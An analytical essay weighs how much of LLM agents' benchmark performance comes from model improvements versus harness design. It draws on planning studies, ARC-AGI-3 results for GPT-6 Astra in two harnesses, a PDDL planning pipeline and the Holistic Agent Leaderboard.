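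Some of the benefit of a team of agents may come from each member's written instructions. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) converts teams into a single agent that chooses from a library of those instructions. The single agent performed nearly as well as the teams, with far fewer tokens and less delay. Its choices got worse once the library passed a certain size, mainly when many of the instructions were similar. Sorting the instructions into groups helped. A team can therefore be useful for keeping similar jobs separate, even when one model could do them all.

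### The case for better models

The best-known agent designs, with their loops, critics and memory files, date from 2022 and 2023. If such designs were enough, agents should have become reliable then. In Corrêa and colleagues' planning tests, each model had one attempt and no tools, yet GPT-5 solved about ten times as many problems as GPT-4.1, so a harness can explain almost none of that difference.

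Comparing agents that use the same tools gives a similar result. Roig (2025), in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, read 900 records of three models working with files, spreadsheets and databases. Llama 4 Maverick, with 400 billion parameters, was only slightly better on some tasks than Granite 4 Small, with 32 billion. DeepSeek V3.1 was much more reliable than either, and it also scored higher than DeepSeek V3, which has the same architecture but less reinforcement learning. Roig attributes DeepSeek V3.1's reliability to its training. A typical mistake by the weaker models was to guess how a database was organised, even though the harness let them check.

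Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026) tested agent designs more systematically in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*. They wrote 50 planning tasks in English, ten of them impossible, and gave each a hidden formal model that could check every action. In one condition, a language model read the task and returned a complete plan. In the other, an agent acted one step at a time and could ask to see the current state at any time. An illegal action ended the attempt.

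All four models did worse when acting than when planning in advance. GPT-4o solved 31 of the 40 possible tasks with its best planning prompt but only 16 with its best agent design. Acting should never be worse here, because an agent can use its first four calls to read the whole task, then work out a plan and carry it out, and the limit on calls was high enough for every successful plan in the study.

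The agents checked the current state before only 7.3% of their actions, although the instructions advised them to check when unsure. An illegal action ended about two thirds of their attempts at possible tasks. Across both conditions, they correctly reported that no plan existed in only 32 of 360 attempts at impossible tasks.

| Average success on possible tasks | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
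| Planning in advance: four models | 17% | 61% |
| Planning in advance: six ways of prompting | 28% | 48% |
| Acting step by step: four models | 5% | 37% |
| Acting step by step: three agent designs | 19% | 23% |

Success varied more between models than between harnesses, especially when agents acted step by step. A harness with a built-in critic did no better than the simplest harness. The critic was a second call to the same model with the same history, so it had no better information than the agent. Each rejection also used up one of the agent's calls.

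These figures support the case for better models, but they depend on what Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues chose to compare. Two of the four models were cheap ones, which widened the differences between models, while all three agent designs were variations on one loop. None had the reliable external checker that Kambhampati and colleagues consider essential. Attempts also ended at the first illegal action, which removed one of the main benefits of a harness, the chance to recover. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues recommend adding a checker that blocks illegal actions before they happen. They deliberately used older models without reasoning training, from the GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 families, so the success rates don't describe the best agents of 2026.

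### What would count as robust reasoning

People who credit the models often cite "more robust reasoning", which means little without a test. One workable definition is that a model reasons robustly about a kind of task if it still succeeds when the harness changes, when names are unfamiliar and when an unexpected error occurs.

Earlier results cover the second and third conditions. Disguised names hardly affected Gemini 3.1 Pro's planning, and wrong answers in the record didn't harm the performance of Qwen3 models trained to think. But the two results come from different models, and neither study ran its model in a range of harnesses.

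### ARC-AGI-3 in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar two-dimensional games, provides the clearest comparison of harnesses. The agent gets no instructions and has to find out what its actions do and how to win. Each completed level earns

(actions a typical person needed / actions the agent needed)²,

up to a limit slightly above 1, and later levels count for more. An agent that needs twice as many actions as a person gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. A score of 60% therefore doesn't mean that the agent completed 60% of the levels.

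When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March 2026, the best score was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported much higher scores for GPT-6 Astra, a new OpenAI model, on games that ARC Prize keeps private. The model scored 62.7% in the common harness, which gives every company's model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model writes. It scored 99.9% in a second harness, the "Provider Adapter", which uses OpenAI's own context management to preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condense the history when it gets long.

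| Reasoning effort | Common harness | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The rise from 0.50% to 62.7% mainly reflects the change in model, because both scores come from a minimal interface without tools. It is also the right figure for comparing Astra with earlier models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports instead compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored in the common harness.

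Each row of the table compares harnesses using the same model and reasoning effort. The scores differ by 36 to 81 points depending on the harness. The difference between no reasoning and maximum reasoning is 27.5 points in the common harness but about two in the adapter, so the effect of reasoning effort depends on the harness, and vice versa. ARC Prize bases each score on a single run, so oddities such as a lower score with low effort than with none may be chance, but chance can't explain the large differences.

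The rise from 0.50% to 99.9% splits into 62.2 points from the model and 37.2 from the harness only if the model is changed first. Calculating the split with the harness changed first would require a score for Claude Opus 4.6 with equivalent context management, which the comparison doesn't include. If that score were 1%, the harness would have contributed 0.5 points and the model 98.9, but at 40% the contributions would be 39.5 and 59.9. The two best scores also come from different effort settings.

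OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games in the official harness and 38.3% with retained reasoning and condensed history. Astra was tested on a different set of games, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that better memory alone would have left the previous model far below 99.9%.

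More elaborate harnesses have produced larger gains. Claude Opus 5 officially scored 30.16%, while Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims a nearly perfect score for the same model in the company's own harness. TNW reports that Nvidia built a harness in which Opus 5 completed every level. Such claims need caution because anyone can study the 25 public games, so a harness could be tailored to them. The benchmark's makers released a program that scores 100% on these games by replaying human moves. Before the launch, they had researchers write harnesses while looking at three of the games, then tested the harnesses on the rest. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another.

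The Provider Adapter is much less specialised than that, since it doesn't explain the games, suggest moves or check them. OpenAI says that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves when the history grew too long, so the model had to work out the game again on each turn. OpenAI also says that it trains its models with their reasoning retained. Part of the gap may therefore come from the official harness running the model under conditions it wasn't trained for.

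Retained reasoning may not be the main cause, though. Astra gained 61.5 points from the adapter even with reasoning effort set to none. If that setting turns hidden reasoning off, there was little of it to preserve, and most of the gain must have come from a better record of the game.

OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure, while ARC Prize defends the lower one as the fairer basis for comparison. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied to the July results that official scores leave out provider-specific settings so that every model faces the same conditions. ARC Prize now publishes both figures. Astra only partly meets the first condition for robust reasoning, because it lost more than a third of its score when the change of harness made its memory worse. Even so, it is still far more capable than an agent that scored 0.50%.

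### When the harness does the planning

*End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a harness that takes over the search for a plan, whereas the adapter only helped the model remember. A language model translates an English description of the problem into the formal language that planning programs read, and a conventional planning program then searches for a plan. If the formal description contains errors, a validator reports them and the model chooses which of several specialised prompts to use for the repair, for up to four rounds. Finally, the model translates the plan back into English.

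La Malfa and colleagues tested the system with several models on four sets of PlanBench problems, two of which use disguised names, and on three kinds of scheduling problem.

| Problems | GPT-5.4 alone | GPT-5.4 in the pipeline | Gemini 3 Flash alone | Gemini 3 Flash in the pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depots | 21.3% | 90.0% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Logistics | 49.3% | 100% | 96.8% | 97.5% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 33.3% | 100% | 97.0% | 97.3% |
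| Disguised logistics | 7.3% | 100% | 97.5% | 97.3% |
| Calendar scheduling | 82.9% | 85.3% | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| Meeting planning | 85.3% | 81.3% | 84.4% | 84.0% |
| Trip planning | 5.3% | 3.3% | 98.4% | 98.0% |

The pipeline raised GPT-5.4's scores on the planning problems by 51 to 93 points but barely changed Gemini 3 Flash's, which were already close to the maximum. GPT-5.4's perfect scores show only that it can describe these problems accurately in a formal language, because the planning program solved them.

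GPT-5.4's scores without the pipeline are suspiciously low. It averaged about 28% on the four sets of planning problems, while the smaller GPT-5-mini averaged 76.6% on the same sets without help. A newer and larger model is unlikely to be that much worse at planning, so much of the gap may come from how GPT-5.4 was run, for example with little reasoning before answering. If so, the pipeline made up for how the model was run more than for a lack of planning ability.

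In trip planning, the answer key counts a travel day as time spent in both cities, but La Malfa and colleagues found that two other OpenAI models counted it only in the city of departure. A planning program can't correct this difference, because it is about what the question means.

The pipeline can also make results worse. On hard Sokoban problems, it raised GPT-5's success rate from 34% to 40% but lowered Gemini 3 Flash's from 76% to 68% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 78% to 20%. This may be because a planning program solves the problem exactly as described, so a small error in the description can ruin the answer. A model that works directly from the original question doesn't need this description.

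Small differences in the table mean little, because another language model, GPT-5-mini, graded the answers. When it graded the same answers three times, GPT-5.4's success rate varied by up to 12 points, which is far too little to explain the gains on the planning problems.

### Matching models to harnesses

Each of these comparisons involves one benchmark or a few harnesses. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) reports 21,730 agent runs with nine models on nine benchmarks in programming, web browsing, scientific research and customer service. Not every combination was tried, but several benchmarks had two harnesses.

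On one web benchmark, the better harness depended on the model. Anthropic's models did better in a harness called Browser-Use, while OpenAI's did better in one called SeeAct. Running the whole benchmark cost $171 with GPT-5 in SeeAct and $1,577 with Claude Sonnet 4 in Browser-Use, although the two agents' accuracy differed by only two percentage points.

Harnesses designed for a particular benchmark usually beat a general one. They won 11 of 12 comparisons on repairing software and 9 of 12 on reproducing published research. The second result could be luck, since a fair coin lands heads at least nine times in 12 about 7% of the time, but the first is hard to dismiss. Specialised harnesses may win because their developers built in knowledge of the task, so these results do not show that they make models better at reasoning. In an extreme case, Kapoor and colleagues discovered that one customer-service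 harness included examples from the test, and they excluded its results.

Their records also show how agents recover from errors, the third condition. On two of the three benchmarks they examined for this, even successful runs almost always included at least one failed tool call. Agents that corrected such a failure, or a missed instruction, were 1.5 to 4 times as likely to complete the task. Agents that checked their results with tools were also 13% to 87% more successful. The researchers observed these habits rather than assigning them, so easier tasks or better models may explain some of the difference. In roughly 40% of failed tasks, the agent had met an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file, so the software around the model was partly responsible for some failures that appeared to be the model's.

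### People also use notes and tools

It seems unfair to judge a language model's planning without its harness when we don't judge people's planning without the help they normally use. An architect works with drawings, software and an engineer who checks the loads, and we don't conclude from this that architects can't plan.

This objection is persuasive for memory. A person playing one of the ARC-AGI-3 games remembers the reasoning behind the last move without any software, so the Provider Adapter may be closer to the human situation than the common harness is. Other tools can give the model an advantage over the people it is compared with. The people ARC Prize tested had no scratch pad and couldn't run code. When Astra played in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which gave it a scratch pad and let it run code, ARC Prize treated the results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

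It also matters whether the model or a developer designed the help. In PRO-LONG, Astra wrote its own software for each game, so part of the harness was the model's own work. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then others for combat and moving guards, and it used another to compare its predictions with what happened. But when a developer writes the rules of a game into a prompt, or cuts a tower puzzle into single moves, the developer has done some of the planning.

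How much credit the model deserves therefore depends partly on where one draws the line between it and the harness. A more practical reason to separate the two is to predict how an agent will perform when something changes. A company that uses an agent exactly as it tested it needs to know only how often the whole system succeeds. If it changes the model, the tools or the kind of task, it also needs to know what each part contributed. On disguised logistics problems, GPT-5.4 scored 100% in the pipeline and Gemini 3 Flash scored 97.5% by itself, so the two look interchangeable. But the planning program would be useless on similar work whose rules nobody can state formally. GPT-5.4 might then fall back towards the 7.3% it scored alone, while Gemini 3 Flash would lose nothing, because it never relied on the program.
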